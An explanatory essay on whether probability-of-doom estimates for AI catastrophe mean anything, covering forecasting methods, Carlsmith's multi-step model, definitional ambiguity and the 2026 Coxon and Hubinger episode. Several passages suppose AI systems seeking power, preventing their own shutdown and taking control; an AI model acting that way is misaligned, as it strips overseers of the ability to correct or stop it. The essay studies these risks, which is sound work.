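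Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, uses a six-sided die to distinguish randomness from ignorance. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, but you also don't know what is on the other three faces. Between one and four of the six faces have a star. You might guess that the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but only by assuming that the hidden faces resemble the ones you have seen. Lohn thinks that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance. A p(doom) of 25% could come from someone with plenty of evidence on both sides or from someone with almost none.

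In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch develops the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge. If you could say today what scientists will discover in 2050, you would already have discovered it. Deutsch writes that people in 1900 had never conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they did not even consider them unlikely. He rejects the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilization had a 50% chance of surviving this century, because its survival depends on what people learn, including how to prevent disasters that nobody has yet imagined.

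Deutsch's argument is a good reason to distrust any detailed account of how superintelligence would behave or how people would control it. But people may still be able to forecast some things that depend on discoveries. The length of coding task that AI can complete has grown fairly steadily for years, although nobody could have listed the ideas behind that growth in advance. If the argument ruled out every probability of extinction, it would also rule out every date for automated AI research. It also applies to reassurance as much as to alarm, because the discoveries that would keep people safe are as unknown as those that would endanger them.

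Keynes himself accepted that people have to act despite their ignorance, and that they then behave as if they had calculated the odds. The main defenses of p(doom) also start from the need to act despite ignorance.

### Scott Alexander's defense

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander argues that people already state probabilities whenever they call something "unlikely". Reaching Pluto by 2050 is very unlikely, and reaching another galaxy by then is even less likely. A speaker can express the difference with increasingly elaborate phrases or with numbers from 0 to 100, which everyone can compare. He thinks refusing to use the numbers only makes people harder to understand.

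He also argues that a percentage doesn't imply much knowledge. You would give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and you would give the same chance to a coin you think someone has weighted if you don't know which way. A probability expresses the balance between outcomes, and readers can ask separately how much evidence supports it. On this view, Lohn's two people with a p(doom) of 25% are both using the number correctly and only need to add a sentence about their evidence.

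Alexander's best example is Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. Events that they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. An oil trader who relied on their figures would do better in the long run than one who rounded them up or picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks a number with these properties deserves to be called the chance of the event, even if the event could happen only once.

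The number can be called a probability because people checked hundreds of similar forecasts, which nobody can do for extinction. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics or trips to Mars, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He gave AI a 20% chance of destroying humanity before 2100.

He argues that a person with no knowledge at all should say 50%. Most people object because they know something relevant, for example that most technologies have not destroyed the world. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a trivial invention, so they settle on a figure in between.

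The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* argues against using 50% to represent ignorance. This is an old objection, and Keynes discussed a version of it. Someone who knows nothing and divides the probability evenly would give extinction 50% if the possible outcomes are "AI destroys humanity" and "it doesn't", but 25% if they are extinction, permanent loss of control, a good future with superintelligence and a future without it. Alexander could reply that nobody is so ignorant, and that knowledge soon replaces the starting point. But when knowledge is scarce, the starting point still has a large effect on the answer.

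Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. Alexander has a good answer to anyone who calls p(doom) meaningless, but he gives readers much less reason to prefer his 20% to the superforecasters' 0.38%. To choose between them, readers would have to examine the arguments behind each figure, which he recommends doing anyway.

### Do people's choices reveal a probability anyway?

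Some defenders of p(doom) say that nobody can avoid having one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s that a person's degree of belief is whatever explains the bets they would accept. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had a probability for every event. On this view, a government that chooses to allow superintelligence has an implied p(doom), whether or not it states one.

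If a policy would halve the chance of extinction, and a government considers extinction 1,000 times as bad as the policy's cost, the policy is worthwhile when the chance is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the policy is therefore acting as if the chance were lower. This is a strong point against officials who say they can ignore the risk because nobody knows how large it is.

However, the choice shows only which side of 0.2% the government is on, and only to someone who knows how bad it thinks extinction would be and how well it thinks the policy would work. A government that thought the policy useless would reject it even if it put extinction at 50%. Bets on extinction don't solve the problem. A worried person could take $100 now and promise to repay $200 in ten years if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, this is a fair bet for someone who puts extinction at 50%. But anyone who could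 double the money in ten years by investing it would break even if they put extinction at 0%.

Savage's theorem also applies only to people who follow his rules, and many don't. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two jars of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first jar, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability for the second jar explains both choices, because they imply that red and black each have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from it. Savage's followers call this preference a mistake, while Knight's can call it a sensible dislike of unknown odds.

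*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that none of the theorems usually cited for Bayesian reasoning fully covers problems as complex as the ones real scientists face. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes an alternative in the tradition of Popper. People suggest actions, criticize them and choose the one that survives best, which they can do without calculating a probability. Ramsey's followers would reply that an observer could still infer a probability from the choice. But that number would be no better founded than the choice itself.

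### Can skill at other forecasts carry over?

In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most accurate on short-term questions had no distinctive view of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers to their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. So if nobody can check forecasts of extinction, short-term accuracy in this tournament doesn't help readers choose between them.

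Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, although both groups underestimated it. Across four measures of progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One of those outcomes was an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. These results are a good reason to doubt a low extinction figure that depends on slow progress. They give less support to the experts' higher figure, because many skeptics also doubt that AI would want to kill everyone or could do so, and mathematics results don't bear on that.

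Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, also did no better overall than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that trends would continue. Both rules would miss an event like extinction. One commenter on the tournament noted that several of the best-performing forecasters outside it, including Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that this sample was tiny and had been picked partly by people in the same community.

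The tournament's organizers had expected some of these difficulties. Months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Karger still thinks the numbers are worth collecting. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares them to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. Regular surveys would show how beliefs change after a new discovery or policy, and those changes could be informative even if the estimates themselves were badly wrong.

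### Multiplying the steps

Some researchers try to improve on a single guess by dividing the route to catastrophe into steps. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
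| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a flawed but attractive one | 40% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

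Small errors compound quickly in a calculation like this. The answer should be 12% if each of the first five estimates is ten percentage points too low, and 1.8% if each is ten points too high. Nobody can estimate such steps to within ten points, and a person who is too pessimistic or too optimistic about one step is likely to err in the same direction on the others.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can make the final estimate too low. Ten steps that are each 80% likely multiply to only 11%, so a writer who adds unnecessary steps will make any outcome look improbable. A writer can also forget that the later steps become more likely once the early ones have happened, because AI safety has already gone badly by then. Carlsmith's chain also covers only AI that seeks power by itself, so it leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to build a biological weapon.

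Splitting the question into steps can also push the answer up. People hesitate to give very low probabilities to events they know little about, and 40% can feel like a modest answer. If the true figure for Carlsmith's fifth step were 2% instead of 40%, the total would drop from 5% to about 0.3%. A series of plausible steps also forms a detailed story, which people tend to find more believable than they should.

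Uncertainty about the steps creates a further problem, because the overall estimate depends on how the possible values are summarized and whether the steps' probabilities are linked. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with both values equally likely. If the two probabilities are independent, the four equally likely results for the chance of catastrophe are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, but their median is 9%. If both steps have the same probability, the chance is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises to 41%.

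Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applies this reasoning to a model with several uncertain steps. His best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by factors of ten or more. In the discussion of the paper, he defended geometric averages as the natural choice here but accepted that a reasonable case could be made for ordinary ones. For a person deciding whether to accept a gamble, the ordinary average is usually the right figure, because most of the deaths would occur in the few very dangerous possibilities. A policymaker who used 9% in the two-step example would be ignoring most of the danger.

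A model that divides the risk into steps can also produce almost any answer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four probabilities and chooses values that reproduce the estimates experts have already given, from near zero to near certainty. It calls these values "rough numerical guesses" and makes no prediction of its own. The steps can still show where people disagree. Two people with a p(doom) of 5% might discover that one doubts anyone will build an AI capable of causing extinction, while the other is sure someone will but expects people to keep control of it.

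### Why dates are easier to ground

Forecasts of automated AI research have a better basis than forecasts of extinction, mostly because their early stages leave measurements behind.

| Forecast | Evidence to start from | When people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of coding task AI can complete by the end of next year | Years of repeated measurements | Within months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027 | Trends in AI's contribution to research, and a judgment of how much is enough | Early 2028, if the company is open about it |
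| Superintelligence by 2030 | The same trends, and rough estimates of r | The early 2030s |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | All of the above, and arguments about AI's goals, human control and society's response | 2100, and only if it has not happened |

Forecasters who are wrong about the milestones in the first row find out quickly and can correct their methods, as many did in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that predicting such milestones correctly is evidence of skill at predicting later ones.

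Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that people can make a milestone easy to check by making it less important. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but only because the question's terms defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could pass those exams without being able to replace many workers. Forecasts of SAR have the opposite problem, because the milestone matters a great deal but nobody has measured how much research taste it requires.

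Forecasts further down the table have a weaker basis. Neither fully automated research nor superintelligence has a reference class, and forecasts of superintelligence also depend on rough values of r. Superintelligence is unprecedented, so a person who gives a year for it needs a reason other than lack of precedent for refusing to put a number on extinction.

One good reason not to give a probability of extinction is that such a probability includes all the uncertainty about timelines and adds more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a less extreme disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert's estimate of the chance of this by 2100 was five times higher if AI progresses rapidly until 2030 (10%) than if it progresses slowly (2%).

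Better forecasts of when dangerous AI could be built would not settle the other steps in the argument for extinction. In Carlsmith's model, certainty that people will be able to build such an AI would raise the overall probability only from 5% to 8%. The other steps concern how hard the AI is to control, what it would try to do and whether people could stop it. METR's measurements of coding tasks can't supply those probabilities.

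## What would the number be a probability of?

Some people object to p(doom) because they don't know which event it describes. A clearer question might resolve their objection, but better evidence about AI would not. The objection could therefore justify refusing to give any number, or only refusing when the question is vague.

### What the term leaves open

| Left open | Some possible meanings |
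|---|---|
| Outcome | Everyone dies; nearly everyone dies; people survive but permanently lose control |
| Cause | AI acting by itself; people using AI as a weapon; anything at all, including nuclear war |
| Deadline | Within ten years; by 2100; ever |
| Condition | If someone builds superintelligence; if nobody slows down; whatever people actually do |

The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists four meanings of the term that people confuse: AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, AI kills everyone within 80 to 200 years, everyone dies soon after AGI arrives, or everyone dies soon after superintelligence arrives. According to a footnote, Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. If he still meant that when he asked Demis Hassabis for his p(doom) in July 2025, the question Hassabis declined to answer covered any point in the future.

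People who agree about the future can seem to disagree if they have different outcomes in mind. A commenter on the essay imagines Alice and Bob, who both think AI will very probably take power away from humans without killing them. Alice counts this as doom, so she puts the probability of doom at 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks humans will probably stay in charge. He expects them to lose power and accepts that in exchange for having AI, and this is the disagreement they should be discussing.

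Conversely, two people can give the same number while expecting different outcomes, as a contributor to *Taboo P(doom)* points out. One may expect AI to kill everyone, while the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and people may live very well. Preventing these outcomes would probably take different measures.

Some of the disagreement is moral. One commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* would replace "doom" with at least four outcomes, based on whether humans die out and whether the future contains much of value. Someone who thinks conscious machines could have good lives might not see human extinction as the loss of everything. So two people could expect the same events but give different numbers for p(doom).

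A person's p(doom) also depends on which causes of catastrophe they count. When a reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* asked whether the figure should include dangers other than AI, its author agreed that this was another source of confusion, because one person's high number might come from a fear of bioterrorism. Another commenter gave a hypothetical example in which AI has a 5% chance of directly causing an avoidable catastrophe and a 15% chance of preventing one, while humans have a 50% chance of causing one with or without AI. Someone who accepted those figures could give a p(doom) of 5% or around 50%, depending on what they counted, even though AI is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

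### The phrase "no longer in control"

In November 2026, after the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward, Eli Lifland wrote publicly that he feared humans might be "no longer in control" of their future in as little as three months to a year. A pseudonymous writer on AI, janus, asked whether people meant something concrete by this, such as an AI preventing humans from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee known as roon agreed that the phrase was confusing. He wrote that some people were using it as a euphemism for the extinction of everyone, and others for something as mild as gradual disempowerment.

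These events could have very different probabilities over the same 12 months. Some would also be easier to detect than others. Extinction would be unmistakable and a failed shutdown would be hard to miss, but people might lose control gradually without noticing. Janus also asked, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?", a question that can't be answered from Lifland's sentence.

Paul Christiano was more careful in a lecture that week. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as saying there is a high risk of an "AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He treated the number of deaths as a separate question, and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during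 the takeover or soon after.

With that definition, listeners can ask for one probability of a takeover and another of mass death if a takeover happens. But the subtitle of Wells's article says that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than "reasonably likely" and "many". Wells may have been drawing on another part of the lectures. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano told his audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of their death. However, the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. If AI had a 30% chance of killing someone and no other cause had more than 20%, AI would be the most likely cause, but the person would probably die of something else.

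A careful definition of takeover may also leave out other ways of losing power that people fear. *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover* (2025), a Future of Life Institute interview with David Duvenaud, treats such a loss as a separate scenario.

### Does a definition solve the problem?

*Stop talking about p(doom)* objects to the term but accepts the use of probabilities. It recommends specifying exactly which possible events you mean when talking to someone who understands probability, and using ordinary language with anyone else, such as "we're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

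If vagueness is the only complaint, defining the outcome solves it. Someone who won't give a p(doom) could still say, "I think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2050." One AI safety researcher commenting on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* says the term's biggest problem is that it could mean takeover, extinction or the loss of all future value, but considers "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a perfectly reasonable question.

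The essay *varieties of doom* describes a refusal based on what the number would mean. Its author sometimes gave a p(doom) of 12% in private, while warning that "doom" seemed to combine several ideas, but then decided not to give any number in public, at least until they could separate its "layers". They count seven. In the mildest, people feel they no longer need one another because machines do everything better. In another, armies and employers come to prefer machines, and the human population dwindles. In a more violent one, an AI species wipes people out.

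The author also worried that others would treat the number as support for a particular policy, and imagined someone in 1900 who puts the chance of doom from the greenhouse effect at 20%. An opponent demands a ban on all machines that emit carbon dioxide and calls the person reckless for disagreeing. But the 20% figure doesn't indicate how soon the harm would come, how bad it would be or whether people could deal with it later, so it can't justify a ban.

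Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has different reasons for declining to give a number. He told an interviewer that he was "not particularly confident" in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. His wording suggests he may have a figure in mind. Defining the outcome better would not address either reason.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that vague numbers can still be useful. Its author asks people at AI companies for their p(doom) to find out what to discuss next. In the author's view, someone who says less than 1% probably needs to hear the basic arguments, and someone who says 80% is ready to talk about what to do. The person's reasons for the number matter more than the number itself. This approach works best with people new to the subject, and the author thinks those who already know the arguments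 should discuss specific events instead. But Alice's and Bob's numbers differed by 85 percentage points only because of a definition, so the person asking also needs to find out what the number refers to.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that defining an event doesn't make its estimated probability accurate, because forecasters still have to decide which past events to compare it with.

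### Yudkowsky's objection

Many people associate p(doom) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who dislikes it. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they began trading p(doom) instead. He objects to both, and thinks timelines are the sillier badge of identity.

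He gives five reasons:

- A useful probability of doom depends on what people do.
- People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how things work.
- The estimates are very rough, and forcing intuitions into numbers may distort a person's thinking.
- Most people have not had the training they would need to express such a number meaningfully.
- People use the number socially, like an astrological sign.

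The first two points concern the question itself. The third and fourth would apply even to a perfectly defined event, so defining the event would answer only part of his objection. Others assign him a number anyway. Cosmos Institute, for example, lists him at roughly 95% to 100%.

Another user replied that Yudkowsky had encouraged the habit with his essay *Death with Dignity*, which described humanity's chances of success in "log-odds". Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so each doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 33% to 50%. Yudkowsky answered that he had written about fighting to change the log-odds and had never tried to give an absolute number. The two are different, because a person can believe that an action doubles humanity's odds without knowing what the odds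 were to begin with.

Instead of p(doom), he suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answer would reveal much more about how someone thinks the danger works. Someone who names a worldwide ban on superintelligence probably thinks nobody could control it, while someone who names better security at AI companies is probably more worried about theft or misuse.

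Commenters found problems with this question too. It is unclear whether the policy would be set by a company, a government or a group of countries. Several measures might be enough together even if none is strictly necessary. One commenter compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. Another thought the critics were being pedantic, since someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new one will work.

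The most serious problem is the word "prevent". Few policies could reduce the chance of extinction to zero, and a commenter asked whether Yudkowsky meant reducing it to 50%, 10% or 1%. Two people could name different policies just because they have different standards of safety. To find out whether that is why they differ, they would have to tell each other how much risk they would accept and how much they think each policy would leave, and both are probabilities.

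The LessWrong post that reproduces the thread favors keeping the numbers and improving them. It suggests that most people give a numerical range, because words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people. It also suggests separating the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, from the overall chance of doom.

A commenter objected that developers will have different techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the real danger. Others would then quote it as a forecast of what will happen. That is a good reason to repeat the condition whenever the figure is given.

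### Dangerous technology or a poor response?

Yudkowsky's first reason is the core of the objection from agency, which is that the outcome depends on what people choose to do. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that people treat p(doom) as fixed, like the Planck constant in physics, even though effective global regulation might make it much lower. The commenter thinks that leaving out this possibility encourages people to feel that nothing they do matters.

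An unconditional p(doom) combines an estimate of how dangerous AI is with an estimate of how well society will respond. Suppose Carla thinks AI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe without regulation and a 10% chance with it, and she is 90% sure that governments will regulate. Her overall figure is 6% plus 9%, or 15%. Dev thinks the chance is 15% whatever governments do. They have the same p(doom), but only Carla thinks regulation would reduce the risk.

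*In partial defence of p(doom)* puts its author's p(doom) at around 80%, and attributes most of the other 20% to the possibility that the US government will stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. So the author thinks doom is nearly certain if nobody stops superintelligence from being built. Someone who heard only "80%" might think the technology itself had a one in five chance of turning out well.

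Rob Bensinger tried to separate the two in a 2021 survey that he sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Neither of his questions mentioned extinction. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

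Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. According to Infobae, Christiano expects the real chance to be much lower because the industry will not go that fast, although he thinks the risk is still exceptionally high with realistic government responses. He added that any figure expresses a subjective opinion. Summarizing his view as "50%" would be misleading because it omits the condition.

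The objection is a good reason to replace a single unconditional number with several conditional ones, but not to refuse to give any number. People often forecast things that depend on human choices, such as elections and wars. Climate scientists don't know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they estimate the warming for several levels of emissions. An AI researcher could likewise give one probability of catastrophe with an international pause and another without it.

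This argument is stronger for people who can change the outcome. A voter deciding how to vote gains little from predicting their own vote. When the head of an AI company gives an unconditional p(doom), they are partly forecasting their own decisions, and the public might reasonably prefer a commitment about what they will do. Most people have so little influence that they can estimate society's response as they would anything else, though large groups of them can still change it.

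Conditional forecasts can also mislead, because they can make a policy that reduces risk look as if it increases it. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe, and a pause would halve the chance of catastrophe either way, from 40% to 20% if AI is very dangerous and from 2% to 1% if it is fairly safe. Suppose also that governments, which are more likely to pause when they see alarming evidence, have an 80% chance of pausing if AI is very dangerous and a 20% chance if it is fairly safe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 16% given only that governments have paused, and about 10% given only that they haven't.

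The pause halves the danger in every case, but the forecast is higher with a pause than without one, because a pause is a sign that AI is dangerous. Someone choosing a policy needs to ask what would happen with and without a pause if AI were equally dangerous in both cases. Yudkowsky appears to want this when he asks for "action-conditional doom".

### How a change of date changes the risk

The probability of catastrophe by a given date also depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive early enough to cause one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2035 if superintelligence arrives by then. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, the total probability is 20% multiplied by the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2035. If new evidence leads the forecaster to raise the chance of arrival from 30% to 70%, the total rises from 6% to 14%, even though the forecaster's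 view of how dangerous superintelligence is has not changed.

A shorter timeline could change that view too, by leaving less time for safety research, testing and legislation. The 20% is an average over different arrival dates. The forecaster might, for example, put the danger at 30% if superintelligence arrives before 2030, and at 15% if it arrives between 2030 and 2035.

| | Chance of arrival before 2030 | Chance of arrival from 2030 to 2035 | Chance of catastrophe by 2035 |
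|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new evidence | 10% | 20% | 3% + 3% = 6% |
| After the new evidence | 50% | 20% | 15% + 3% = 18% |

The total now triples. The forecaster's opinion about the danger at each date hasn't changed, but the average danger if superintelligence arrives by 2035 has risen from 20% to about 26%, because more of the probability falls in the years when people would be less prepared. For someone who thinks delay adds danger, for example by letting less careful developers catch up, a shorter timeline would lower the average.

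Forecasters can use the same arithmetic to check their consistency. Someone who raises the chance of arrival from 30% to 70% but leaves the total at 6% has cut the conditional danger from 20% to about 9%. They may have a good reason, such as a breakthrough in controlling AI, but they should be able to say what it is.

With a later deadline, the expected arrival date of superintelligence can matter much less. A person who is 95% sure that it will arrive by 2100, and who puts the danger at 20% whenever it arrives, puts the total risk for the century at 19%. Moving the most likely arrival from 2060 to 2030 doesn't change that total, though it greatly raises the risk in the next decade. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought many people have a high p(doom) by 2100 but a low one by 2030. These people expect today's language models to fall short of AGI but think a later kind of AI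 would be hard to control.

Christiano's figures show how much a revised timeline could change an estimate of risk. In September 2026 he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. In November he said, with low confidence, that he thought sustained acceleration of AI progress was about two-thirds likely, up from about 50% two months earlier. If all of the three-year risk depended on that acceleration, a 15% risk and a 50% chance of acceleration would imply a 30% risk given acceleration. Raising only the chance of acceleration to two-thirds would then raise the three-year risk to 20%.

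## What does publishing a number do to the debate?

Some researchers have a probability of extinction in mind but fear that if they share it, the public will mistake a guess for a measurement, journalists will leave out its conditions, and the number will draw attention away from other harms. In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher published his figure, and some journalists did garble it. Experiments give less support to some of the other fears, and describing the risk only in words causes problems too.

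### One resignation and one reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone by about 2030, but he gave no probability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In a follow-up included in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he said that present models posed a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

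Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. He suggests that the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centers. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for Coxon's claim.

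Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the thread highly concerning and recalled Elon Musk once giving him odds of 10% to 20%, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments when he called for a multinational AI treaty, the radio station Gaydio reports. President Trump said on Thursday that he was not concerned about AI causing extinction and was more worried about losing to China, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules*. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found little urgency among congressional leaders.

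On October 5, Senator Bernie Moreno quoted Hubinger's figure in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He asked how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product could lead to their extinction, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

It is hard to tell how much of this the number caused. The post with the largest audience contained no number. Bernie Sanders announced his proposal to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan might have caused alarm even without a percentage. Harford wondered whether his "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" was to blame.

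### Does a number look more exact than it is?

Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the number. He may be right about what people assume, but he offers no data on it.

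Axios similarly wrote that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, but that people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Hubinger claimed little precision. His "more than 10%" covers everything from 11% to near certainty, and he called it a personal view. The political scientist who writes the newsletter Hegemon warns that such figures can create an "illusion of precision", but accepts them as long as everyone understands that they express subjective confidence.

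In the most relevant experiments, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals assessments of risky actions, with the probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. If numbers created false confidence, we would expect these professionals to have been more willing to support them.

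But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones. So a number may mislead the person who produces it more than the person who hears it. The participants were professionals considering security decisions, so the general public might react differently to a number on social media.

### What happens to the conditions?

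Articles have garbled Hubinger's estimate. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed his figure to Coxon and cut the deadline from ten years to about four. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" and added "without proper safeguards", a condition that was not in Hubinger's estimate.

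Of these errors, fitting the same risk into four years makes it more alarming, while adding the condition that there are no safeguards makes it less alarming. The chance without safeguards should be higher than the overall chance, so if it is only 10%, the overall chance must be lower.

Journalists and politicians also put figures for different events side by side. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction. Axios listed this among estimates of human extinction, and Moreno cited it in his letter together with Hubinger's figure.

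Reporters can avoid these mistakes. *'AI could kill all humans'*, in Financial Express, kept both the "greater than 10%" figure and the ten-year period. It also explained that Hubinger was speaking for himself and considered today's models low-risk. A few articles aren't enough to tell how often reporters get it right.

Warnings without numbers can be misrepresented too. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, although Hubinger had described a danger without threatening anyone.

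### Does the first number anchor the rest?

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asking what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

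Someone with no settled view on the risk from AI who hears an estimate of 10% will probably give an answer closer to 10% than they otherwise would have. In the study that Grace and colleagues cite, people gave far lower estimates of existential risk after seeing the odds of other rare events.

The September episode is weak evidence of anchoring, though. Hegemon describes a "bidding war" that Hubinger started at 10%, with Hinton, Musk and Amodei at up to 25%. But all three had given such figures before Hubinger's post, and commentators compared them afterwards. The post also can't have anchored the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022, whose median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome from losing control of AI was 10%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

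The experts surveyed could have influenced one another over the years. Survey organizers can limit the problem by collecting each person's estimate before showing them anyone else's. Publishing a number to 100 million people makes that harder.

### Taking sides

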